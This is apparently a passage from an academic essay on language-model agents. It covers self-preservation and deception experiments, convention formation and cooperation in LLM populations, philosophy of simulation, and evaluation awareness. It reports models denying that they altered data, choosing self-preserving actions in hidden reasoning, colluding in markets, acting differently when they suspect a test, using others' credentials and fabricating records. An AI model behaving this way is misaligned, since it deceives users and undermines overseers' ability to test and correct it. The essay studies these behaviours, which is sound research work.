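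*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal it has been given. It estimates those abilities from smaller tasks and compares them with the model's performance on a larger task that combines the smaller ones. This helps avoid mistaking a lack of ability for a failure to pursue the goal. The safe path in the treasure experiment serves a similar purpose. GPT-4o could clearly walk north, so it did not refuse the poisoned path for lack of ability, but GPT-4o-mini might have.

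"Instinct" is the least suitable of these words. In animals it usually means behaviour that evolved and does not have to be learned. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and Masumori and Ikegami trace the supposed instinct to training text. They often write "survival instinct-like" and leave open whether the agents have formed genuine goals or are matching patterns.

To deceive, an agent must have information that its statement is false and must make the statement because of the belief it will produce in someone else. Lu and colleagues asked the models that had faked a report whether they had altered the company's data. Three of the four denied it, even when the researchers pointed to the evidence. Their denials make an innocent mistake less likely, but the models may have still been playing the part of a dishonest accountant. Dennett could call that deception if the models'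 statements changed as a deceiver's would, for example if they admitted alterations that carried no penalty and denied those that did. Shanahan and colleagues would say that the character was deceiving the company.

In another test from the same paper, where the role is harder to ignore, Lu and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between a safe and a self-preserving action in 1,000 scenarios. The models had to write both a thought that users would see and an "inner" thought that stayed hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the self-preserving action in 0.9 per cent of its visible thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. Lu and colleagues take the hidden thoughts as a sign of what guides a model's actions. But an instruction to write two thoughts, one of them secret, may itself suggest a character with something to hide. One of the Qwen models chose the self-preserving action more often in its visible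 thoughts (25.3 per cent) than in its hidden ones (1.3 per cent), which is hard to explain as an attempt to conceal a wish to survive.

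## Conventions and cooperation among language-model agents

An explanation of how one agent behaves may not explain how a group behaves. For example, a group may settle on a word that none of its members preferred at the start. Philosophers have long argued about whether people can establish a convention without explicit agreement or common knowledge, and some AI researchers claim that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe. Experiments with populations of language-model agents now provide evidence on both questions.

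### Signals without an agreement

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) argues that words can get their meaning by convention without the first speakers having made an agreement, which they would have had no language to make. On Lewis's account, a convention is a solution to a coordination problem, in which people gain by matching their choices and can match in more than one way, such as by all driving on the left or all driving on the right. People conform to one solution, expect others to conform and prefer to conform as long as the others do. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, which roughly means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

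Lewis applied his account of convention to a signalling game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. Lewis's players could reason about each other, but Skyrms asked whether much simpler learners could give the signals a meaning. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* notes that one can picture this kind of learning with urns.

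Suppose the sender has one urn for rain and one for sun, each containing a red ball and a blue ball. When it rains, the sender draws a ball from the rain urn and shows it. The receiver has an urn for each colour, with one ball marked "umbrella" and one marked "hat". If the receiver's draw suits the weather, each player returns the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind. After one success with red in the rain, the sender shows red two thirds of the time when it rains, and the receiver answers red with an umbrella two thirds of the time. This raises the chance of success the next time it rains from 1/2 to 11/18 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2). If the first success had been with blue, blue would have become more likely instead.

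The 2009 proof mentioned earlier shows that players like these end up with a perfect code if there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. In Jeffrey Barrett's simulations with more states, the players sometimes settled on an imperfect code, for example one that used the same signal for two states.

The urn players know nothing about each other, so working signals can emerge without common knowledge. A defender of Lewis could reply that these players have a useful regularity but not a convention, since Lewis defined what a convention is, not how one must begin. The defender would then keep the definition but concede that common knowledge is not needed to produce or maintain the behaviour.

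### How an accidental lead grows

In a naming game, a population has to settle on a name through meetings between pairs. *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods* traces the game to Luc Steels, who wanted to test whether language could organise itself, and credits Baronchelli and others with a simpler version from 2006.

An even simpler version shows how a shared name can develop. Suppose 24 agents meet in pairs, and each agent chooses the name Q or M. Both gain a point if their choices match. Each agent chooses the name that most of its last three partners used. At first the agents have no past partners, so they choose at random. These first choices split exactly 12 to 12 only about 16 per cent of the time, so one name usually starts with a lead.

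Suppose 14 of the 24 agents (58 per cent) happen to choose M. If *p* is M's share and meetings are independent, the chance that at least two of an agent's three partners chose M is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 62 per cent here. If every agent meets three new partners before each choice and chooses what most of them chose, M's share rises on average from 58 per cent to 62, 68, 76, 86, 94 and 99. Chance can still reverse M's lead in a group this small, but that becomes very unlikely once the lead is large.

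M's lead grows because each agent follows the majority of its memories, although no agent prefers M or tries to find a name for the whole group. If each agent copied only its latest partner, M's average share would stay at 58 per cent. Chance fluctuations alone would still eventually lead the group to one name.

### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let language models choose the names. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, usually 24. The models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

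At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five meetings, with both players' choices and points. It described a game of 100 rounds between two players, and did not mention a population or that the partner kept changing. The program shuffled the list every time so that the agents could not coordinate by choosing whichever letter came first.

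All four models formed conventions, three of them within about 15 "population rounds", a measure of time adjusted for group size. Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached consensus at a similar speed.

Some letters won more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A even with an empty memory, and their populations settled on A. The group had simply adopted its members' preference. The more interesting result came when Flint Ashery and colleagues offered only Q and M. With an empty memory, none of the models showed a detectable preference between them, but the populations often did. The last two columns of this table show how many agents with a fixed commitment to the other name it took to overturn a consensus:

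| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In 5,000 trials with an empty memory, Llama 3 chose M 2,435 times, slightly less than half, yet M won all 40 runs. A small initial preference for M that the tests missed can't explain that result. The evidence of collective bias in Claude is much weaker. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time, and the same number of committed agents could overturn either name. Flint Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in all four models, but with these two letters it is clear in only three.

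### Where the group's bias came from

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording what one agent chose after each possible history. After a single meeting, the agent treated the names Q and M almost alike. It nearly always repeated a name that had worked and switched to its partner's name if the two had differed. After two meetings, it favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, the agent chose M 56 per cent of the time on average. As more agents used M, their partners were more likely to succeed with M and keep using it.

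The bias was therefore present in the individual agent's policy, but a test with an empty memory could not reveal it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. This is right about tests that start each agent with an empty memory, but too strong if there is a complete record of what the agent does after every history. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces four live models with such records and reports that the records closely reproduce the behaviour of the live populations.

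Even with a complete record, researchers still have to work out which histories the agents will actually have. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 leaned very slightly towards Q on average, but predicting the winner from that average would have given the wrong letter.

### Overturning a convention

In most mathematical models, a consensus lasts forever once reached, according to *The emergence of consensus*, a primer by Baronchelli. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by starting populations of language-model agents with a full consensus on one name and adding agents that always used the other. Damon Centola and colleagues had found in 2018 that a committed minority of about 25 per cent could overturn a convention among people. In the language-model populations, the minority needed ranged from zero to 67 per cent. The zero was for Llama 3.1 agents, which abandoned the name Q even when no agent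 was committed to the alternative, M.

The lowest figures are less alarming than they look. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 never settled on Q in 40 runs, so the researchers imposed that consensus before testing it. The conventions these models formed themselves lasted until 12.5 per cent of agents (Llama 3) or 42 per cent (Llama 3.1) were committed to the alternative. The comparison between the two models is also uncertain, because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large and their agents remembered three meetings instead of five.

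### Cooperation when interests conflict

Agents in the naming game succeed by choosing the same name, so they have no reason to cheat. Cooperation, like many moral norms, requires an agent to give up something it could have had, so success in the naming game does not show that agents will cooperate. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested both kinds of behaviour in 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

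In one experiment, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the pay-offs used earlier, without access to each other's programs. Five models always cooperated and one never did. People in comparable experiments cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, and none of the models was in that range. A newer release could reverse the behaviour of an older one. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of similar size from the same company, cooperated in every round.

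Bin Tareaf also used a public goods game. Four agents each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each of the four 0.4 points, so a contributor loses 0.6 points on each point it puts in, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 points instead of 20. People typically start by contributing about half their points and end at around 15 per cent. Eight of the 11 models with enough data also started at about half, but none ended near 15 per cent. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed level in three and fell in one. A simple program, designed to contribute more when others do, went from 48 to 7 per cent, which resembled people's behaviour more closely than nearly all the language models did.

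Punishment also affected the models differently from people. People contribute more when they can spend points to reduce the points of those who contribute little, but allowing punishment lowered the models' final contributions in four of the nine cases that Bin Tareaf could compare. The difference may arise partly because most of the models were already contributing more than three quarters of their points by the last round without punishment, so they had little room to increase. But this doesn't explain why contributions fell. They fell most among the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change for the two models that never punished.

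These results show that a finding from one model is poor evidence about language-model agents in general, though, as Bin Tareaf acknowledges, they do not establish how larger models would behave.

### Many copies of one model

A run with 24 copies of a model is one observation of a group, not 24 independent observations. Forty such runs provide good evidence about that model with that prompt. The main naming experiment tested only four models, three of them from one company, so it provides weaker evidence about language models in general.

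Copies may also agree without influencing each other. If every copy chooses A 95 per cent of the time, two agents meeting for the first time will both choose A about 90 per cent of the time. Something like this happened in Bin Tareaf's own naming game. Ten of his 12 models formed conventions, and six reached one after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which his program could detect one. He had kept records of the early meetings for five of those six, and in these the agents matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. He concluded at first that the agents had not negotiated, but they had all seen the list in the same order, and the program had counted any unreadable reply as a vote for the first name.

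Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models still agreed on the same name as before, but took between 75 and 129 meetings. The agents therefore shared a preference for the name itself, and needed some interaction to turn it into a convention. Lewis likewise thought people could solve a coordination problem by choosing whichever option stood out to all of them. To measure how much the interaction contributes, an experimenter could also delete the agents' memories and see how often they still match.

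Another test is to mix different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat the majority of what is in their memory, which is more pronounced in larger models. This tendency is close to the rule in the small example above, except that some agents follow it more strictly than others. Conventions therefore do not require identical agents. However, the families are not fully independent cases, because developers train them on much of the same text.

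### Models that have read about the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that language models have probably read the research on coordination games and may be repeating its results. They showed 14 models the rules of the naming experiment and asked what the rules resembled. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. The models were less able to predict how the game would end.

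Flint Ashery and colleagues report in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that several models, when asked whether the game involved one opponent or a population, always answered one opponent. If each pair stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would not converge. A memorised script also wouldn't lead agents to prefer M to Q, or to give up an established name because a minority kept using another.

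This is a good reply to the suggestion that the models had learned the outcome and reproduced it. It doesn't exclude a more modest kind of contamination, in which the models learned from human writing to repeat what works and to switch after a failure. Those two habits could be enough to produce a convention, though the group's agreement would still be a real effect of the meetings. So contamination matters little to the claim that local habits can produce a convention without a central authority, but it matters much more if someone treats the models' resemblance to people as independent evidence about human societies.

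Asking a model whether it recognises a game does not show that its knowledge of the game affects its behaviour. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, recognition did not predict behaviour. Disguising the names is also inadequate, because a model can recognise a game from its structure. A better test changes the pay-offs so that the familiar behaviour is no longer advantageous.

Bin Tareaf tested 12 language models on the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but people often reject offers below about a third. He changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, which made it profitable to reject any lower offer. Only one model, the only one with special training in reasoning, used the correct threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37,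 as if it were following the human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

A similar sign of memorised behaviour appeared in the prisoner's dilemma. When Bin Tareaf changed the pay-offs so that cooperation was always the better move, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but in this version defecting brought no advantage.

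The same kind of test is harder to interpret in the naming game. Bin Tareaf reports that convention formation was "not reversed" when agents were rewarded for choosing different names, and counts this as a sign of robustness. If "not reversed" means that the agents kept choosing the same name, the result suggests instead that they were not responding to the reward.

### Small changes of wording

Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a narrative and as a list of bullet points, and replaced the letters with random strings. Llama 3 populations still reached a consensus and still favoured some names over others. The researchers did not report the same checks for all their models.

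Bin Tareaf's wider tests produced more exceptions. He separated changes of form, which gave the agents the same information in another way, from changes of content, such as telling them to be selfish. Changes of form had a detectable effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content in 56 of 111. An agent can reasonably act differently when its instructions differ, but some changes of form had large effects. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation in Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. Phi-3 formed a naming convention in 90 per cent of runs when the description of the agent's character was a sentence, and in none when the same description was a table.

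An instruction that might seem neutral to a researcher can matter just as much. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Unlike the larger Llama 3.1 in the earlier experiment, Llama 3.1-8B never formed a convention with the standard prompt, but it always formed one when the prompt described the agents as self-interested.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) warns that any choice of prompt wording can bias an agent's response to a name. It also cites a study of models on a grid in which rewording the prompt changed the strength of the effects but left the overall pattern similar. The naming experiments can support the claim that a population can form a convention even if some prompts fail to produce one, but the claim that a minority of 21 per cent will overturn it may hold only for the prompt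 that produced that figure.

### Ignorance of the group, and the safety of groups

The language-model agents had less common knowledge than Lewis's definition would suggest. Their prompts included no mention of a population, and they made no agreement about names. But they received their instructions in English and had learned habits from people who already had conventions. Skyrms's urn players are better evidence on Lewis's original puzzle because they start without any language. Copies of a model also have an advantage over strangers, because each copy's own inclination is a good guide to what the others will do.

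Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude from the collective bias that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in individuals. The experiment shows only how safe agents could form an unsafe group, since a preference for M harms nobody. If one of the options were harmful, an agent could pass a test with an empty memory and still favour that option after certain meetings. Lee and colleagues cite a case closer to real harm, in which agents competing in a market colluded and divided it among themselves without being told to. Committed minorities are another risk, because someone who took control of a few agents might change what all the others do.

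But a group can also be safer than its members. Suppose that in the small example above, 10 per cent of the agents' first choices are a harmful option. If each agent follows the majority of its last three partners, the harmful share falls on average to 2.8 per cent and then to 0.2 per cent. The process that spreads M from a lead of 14 to 10 also eliminates a rare mistake. To find out which effect a particular group will have, developers need to test its agents with the memories they are likely to acquire there, or run the group.

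## When a result carries over from the simulation to the world

Testing a group of agents before use helps only if they will behave the same way in use. Anyone who simulates something faces a version of this problem. Meteorologists have to compare a simulated storm with real weather, because the program only represents wind and rain. But a trading agent tested in a simulation may be the same program that a company later connects to a stock exchange. In that case, only the simulated market needs to be compared with the real one.

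Other simulated agents are designs for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a team of rescue robots. Engineers learn from simulating them even though there is nothing real to compare them with. Primiero, a philosopher at the University of Milan, has tried to explain how that is possible.

### A model with nothing to copy

In Primiero's example, a physicist simulates the Earth's orbit by choosing the relevant variables and equations, entering the Earth's average distance from the Sun, and having a computer calculate the Earth's position at successive moments. The Earth and the Sun existed before the program, so if the program puts the Earth in the wrong place, the physicist has to change the program or the equations. According to Primiero, philosophers who disagree about whether simulation is a new kind of science mostly share this picture, in which someone starts with a system that needs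 explaining, abstracts a model from it, and then writes the program.

Roboticists often work in a different order. In one of Primiero's examples, a swarm of robots explores an area with nobody in charge. Each robot follows local rules and exchanges information with others, until one can conclude that the area has a certain property and triggers a collective action. The designer starts with a logic, a set of axioms and rules for deriving what the robots should believe and do. This logic is a benchmark for the program, not a description of an existing swarm.

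Suppose ten such robots look for gas leaks, and the swarm sounds an alarm once two of them report gas. Each sensor gives a false reading 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With no leak in the building, the swarm will sound the alarm in about 8.6 per cent of runs. If the designer requires three reports, the figure falls to about 1.2 per cent, though the swarm may react later to a real leak. The runs help the designer choose a threshold, but they don't reveal the true threshold for robot swarms, because there isn't one.

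The program may contain things that the logic lacks. In the logic, a robot's memories must be inferred from the steps of a derivation, while the program stores each robot's beliefs in a table. The program can also record when the swarm starts, reaches its threshold and reacts. If the runs produce a useful behaviour that the logic doesn't predict, the designer may change the axioms to include it.

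Primiero's other example is a network whose members pass on contradictory information. Lazy members accept what they hear, and sceptical ones check it, which takes extra work. Researchers try networks of different shapes to see in which ones the members reach agreement, and how much checking that takes. Again they are looking for the best network to build, and have no existing one to reproduce.

### Knowledge of what one has made

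Primiero takes his principles from the philosophy of information, and cites Luciano Floridi's 2011 defence of constructionism. As Primiero states it, constructionism holds that we can control a model because we constructed it, and that the maker of a model knows it better than anyone can know the world outside it. Two other principles are that models should be controllable, implementable and predictable, and that every model is relative to a level of abstraction. Primiero infers that we learn directly about the model and only indirectly about reality, so we should not generalise conclusions beyond the model's limits.

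The principle suits a swarm whose designer wrote every rule. It is less convincing for an agent that learned its policy, or even for a short program such as a busy beaver, whose author may be unable to work out what it does. People who make something can inspect and change all its parts, but they may not know how it will act.

Primiero also changes the meaning of two standard terms, because their usual definitions assume that the real system comes first:

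| | Usual meaning | Primiero's meaning for artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program does what its model says | The program works well enough to use and includes the variables that matter for its purpose |
| Validation | The model matches the real world | The model has the right variables, gives the right values for them and approximates the system the designer intends |

Both checks are meant to ensure that the designer can control the simulation, changing a setting to move it in the intended direction. This aim replaces the usual one of confirmation, which is to show that a theory fits an independent reality.

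Paul Humphreys had defined a simulation as a computing device that produces solutions to a model which correctly represents some object or process. Primiero offers four conditions instead. A system *S* simulates an artificial system *R* if:

1. *S* is a physical computing device that runs a valid and correct model *B* of *R*.
2. *S* is a verified simulation of *B*, and gives a usable interpretation of *R* that is fit for its purpose.
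3. *S* controls *B*, so that results from the simulation can reshape the model.
4. *S* solves problems formulated within *B*.

The simulated gas detectors can meet these conditions before anyone builds a robot. The fourth condition limits what we can learn from them. We can find out how many reports should trigger this swarm's alarm, because the model contains reports and alarms, but not how robots behave in general.

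### Claims about agents in general

Primiero says that results in the artificial sciences apply only to a limited class of systems that share the same initial constraints. Taken strictly, this seems to rule out testing philosophical claims, which are usually about agents of every kind. But it is sound advice for claims about what most agents do.

But a single example is enough to establish a possibility or refute a universal claim, and a program such as FairBot is itself an agent, so it doesn't have to represent one. Primiero doesn't discuss such uses, but his four conditions don't rule them out.

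Revising the model in response to its runs creates a more serious difficulty. This is good practice in design, but in a test it becomes the tinkering that Dennett warned about. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand what would count against the claim, and treat any later change to the agents, such as Wiegel's corrective rule, as a change to the claim. Primiero's conditions, which he wrote for system designers, don't include this requirement.

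His account also covers only the period before an artificial agent is deployed. Once the robots are working in a real building, researchers can compare the simulation with a reality independent of it, and so can again validate it in the usual sense.

### The same policy in matching surroundings

A result carries over from the simulation to an agent in use if the agent has the same policy and its environment matches the simulated one in every feature on which that policy depends. This is because an agent with the same policy and the same first observation makes the same choice, or chooses with the same probabilities. If the environment responds in the same way, the agent's next observation is also the same, and so on through the run. Other features of the environment may differ. For example, Tit for Tat responds only to its opponent's last move, so its creator can ignore everything else about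 the opponent.

The simulated walking robots mentioned earlier illustrate the second condition. Cherep and colleagues report that the oscillator also kept working when the controllers moved from simulation to physical robots, while the learned policies did much worse. The oscillator ignored its sensors, so fewer differences between the simulation and the world could disturb it.

A policy can depend on conditions that aren't obvious. Suppose that all the false readings come from kitchen steam, which sets off all ten gas sensors at once. Each sensor is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, as in the simulation, but the swarm now sounds a false alarm 5 per cent of the time whether it requires two reports or ten. Its rule depended on the sensors' errors being independent, which nobody had listed as a relevant feature of the building.

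Even when an agent behaves the same way in the simulation and in the world, the consequences may differ. Cherep and colleagues cite a controller that could only switch a simulated robot's motors fully on or fully off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard tests, but such abrupt switching can damage a real machine, and the tests didn't measure damage. In another case they cite, the same learning algorithms ranked differently on two versions of a task that seemed equivalent. A tester who thinks two environments are close enough should therefore change one feature at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Cherep, two of those colleagues and others have built software for this that intercepts real web pages and alters details such as prices and ratings before an agent sees them.

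Two language-model agents can run on the same model and still have different policies. Van Duijn and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent, and note that it may adapt the agent's policy in response to feedback. Changing the prompts or tools can therefore produce a different agent, and so can a few weeks of use. Developers also sometimes test a version of a model that refuses less often, to measure its capabilities. The results are better evidence of what the model is able to do than of what the released version will do.

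The tools, memory and other agents in an agent's environment commonly differ between test and use. A test may replace a payment service with an imitation that always responds promptly, and an agent that did well there might pay twice when the real service is slow to confirm. Memory can differ too, as the naming experiment showed. An assistant that has worked for someone for months has a history that no tester wrote. An agent tested with copies of itself, which share its inclinations, may later deal with unfamiliar agents, some of them hostile.

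An agent's mistakes can do more harm in the world than in a simulation, because a tester can restore a deleted file, while a customer may lose the only copy. If nothing the agent observes reveals this difference, it will behave the same way in both settings and do more harm in the world. If something does reveal it, the agent may also behave differently.

Differences between a test and real use matter more the longer an agent runs. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of meeting a kind of situation that the test left out, the chance of meeting at least one is just under 10 per cent over 100 steps and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI reports pausing internal use of a new model after a series of incidents. It concluded that tests should match real use in both the kinds of task and their length, and it built new tests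 from the failures it had observed. The company says improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is the right kind of evidence that results carry over, because it compares test results with later behaviour in use. However, outsiders may not have checked it.

### Agents that stand in for people

Some researchers use language-model agents to simulate humans, for example to predict how people would answer a survey or respond to a policy. The agent is then like the simulated storm, because it represents something else. The researcher must therefore show that the agent responds as people do, as well as that the simulated environment matches the real one.

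Cherep and colleagues think that using language-model agents to stand in for people could speed up the social sciences, but they cite several studies of the method's limitations and want tests to establish when the agents behave like people. In their own research on shopping, leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to prices, ratings and nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. A shop that tested a "best seller" label on such agents would probably overestimate its effect on customers. Cherep and colleagues also cite research in which language models assumed people were more rational than they are.

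The 2025 and 2026 disputes over the naming and cooperation experiments were partly about the same issue, because a model trained on the research may resemble people without being independent evidence about them. Bin Tareaf's models often did not resemble people at all.

Simulated agents would be most useful on new questions, but their answers there are the hardest to validate because there are no human data for comparison. Researchers can compare agents with people on questions that people have already answered, but the published answers may be in the models' training data. They can instead collect unpublished answers from a small group of people and check whether the agents predict them. A good match supports using the agents for similar questions, but it may not last when conditions change, since different rules can produce the same answers, as Grüne-Yanoff argued about the Pueblo households.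 Researchers also can't treat a thousand copies of one model as a sample of a thousand people.

Less demanding uses need less validation. A researcher may notice that a survey question is ambiguous when agents misread it, and can use agents to help choose which of fifty experiments to try first on people. If the agents are wrong, the researcher loses some time but doesn't draw a false conclusion about people.

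### False assumptions

Philosophers' own models of people often have much simpler agents than these. Eckhart Arnold, Michael Thicke and other philosophers have questioned the value of such models. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman say the complaint they hear most often is that a model contains too many false assumptions for anyone to learn anything from it. A political philosopher told one of them that an economic model could not be relevant to philosophy, because philosophers want valid arguments with true premises.

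Mayo-Wilson and Zollman admit that their models are false, and ask whether the false assumptions undermine the models' purpose. Signalling games, for example, can show that very simple learners could develop something like the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Even if the monkeys did not learn in exactly this way, the model shows that scientists may not need to credit them with complex mental states to explain the calls. Another model may show that a variable philosophers had ignored is important, as Mayo-Wilson's own work did for honest miscommunication between people who rely on each other's testimony.

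Defenders of simulation argue that physicists also make false assumptions, such as that planets are perfect spheres, and still reach correct conclusions about the actual world. A model resembles the world in some respects, and we infer that it resembles it in others. Whether that inference is correct depends on the facts, so nobody can establish it by reflection alone. The comparison with physics supports their case less than they suggest. Astronomers know that they can treat planets as spheres because they have checked the resulting predictions against the planets' observed positions. A philosopher who models a scientific community usually has no similar record of tested predictions.

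A related objection, which Mayo-Wilson and Zollman attribute to Thicke and others, is that philosophers' models lack validation. They answer that showing something is possible often requires no validation, and that some decisions can't wait for it. Governments had to act on early models of COVID-19 before anyone could test them properly. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman add that arguments without a model also rest on untested assumptions. A two-page proposal in a medical journal for reforming science may include real data and statistics, but its predictions about how scientists would respond to new incentives are often unstated guesses.

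They conclude that a weak inductive argument, properly understood, is better than none. That seems right as long as people understand that it is weak, but an exact figure from an untested model can easily look more reliable than the hunch it replaced. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman recognise a similar danger, that modellers will adopt an implausible assumption because it is easy to code in their programming language and then become too confident in the results.

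The objection has less force when the simulated agents are artificial and don't stand in for anything else. A simulation can be wrong about Tit for Tat's environment but not about its decision rule, because the program is that rule. For language-model agents, one assumption about the environment has become particularly hard to satisfy.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may be able to tell that it is being tested, however closely the test imitates real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If the agent's policy depends on whether it seems to be in a test, its behavior in the simulation may not carry over to real use.

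Models now seem to recognise tests often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports figures from the company's own document on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during safety tests and had a judge score each transcript. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how the model's behaviour changed. They would include a model that becomes more careful in a test, and so looks safer than it is, as well as one that becomes careless because nothing is at stake, and so looks more dangerous than it is.

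A model may behave differently in a simulation than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. The researchers compared a safety test with similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

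Hsu and Arnesen report that the models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. They also say that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

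An experiment on another model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), also on LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Fable 5.2 into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Adding one sentence isolates a cause better than comparing tests with records of use. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task. A model may also treat such a sentence as a hint about how to behave, which it would not get by noticing a test for itself.

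Telling models they might be monitored can have a similar effect. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. How often they followed the rule depended on whether the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 points across models, so a correction for one model would be badly wrong for another.

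Other research suggests that recognising a test often doesn't change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, also treats recognising a test and acting differently because of it as separate. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six models studied, but a probe may detect a difference that the model never uses.

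Measurements of how well models recognise tests are also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The ranking of the models could depend on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. A question that drew accurate answers from one model could leave another performing close to chance.

All this weakens the inference from a clean test record. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs without a failure, but in 600 of them it mentions that it may be in a test. By the rule of three, all 1,000 runs together would put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent. Only the other 400 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they give a limit of 0.75 per cent. Even this limit assumes the agent mentions every test it recognises and that the 400 runs are otherwise typical of real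 use. One outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, confirm that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Testers can make their imitations more realistic, but OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistencies, so a test that seemed real to one may look artificial to the next. Testers can also measure how signs of a test affect behavior by adding or removing them and recording what changes, as peralice did. Developers can try to train models to act the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, because the consequences may be real. In 2026, some evaluations did turn out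 to be connected to real systems, which the agents under test then attacked.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes two methods besides fixed tests. One is to monitor models during training and use. Monitoring real use doesn't require imitating it, but it finds a failure only after it has happened. The other is adversarial auditing, in which other agents use a great deal of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that had used someone else's credentials to finish a task and models that had fabricated records without telling the user. An audit can show that a model is capable of a failure, but not how often users will meet one, because it looks for the worst cases.
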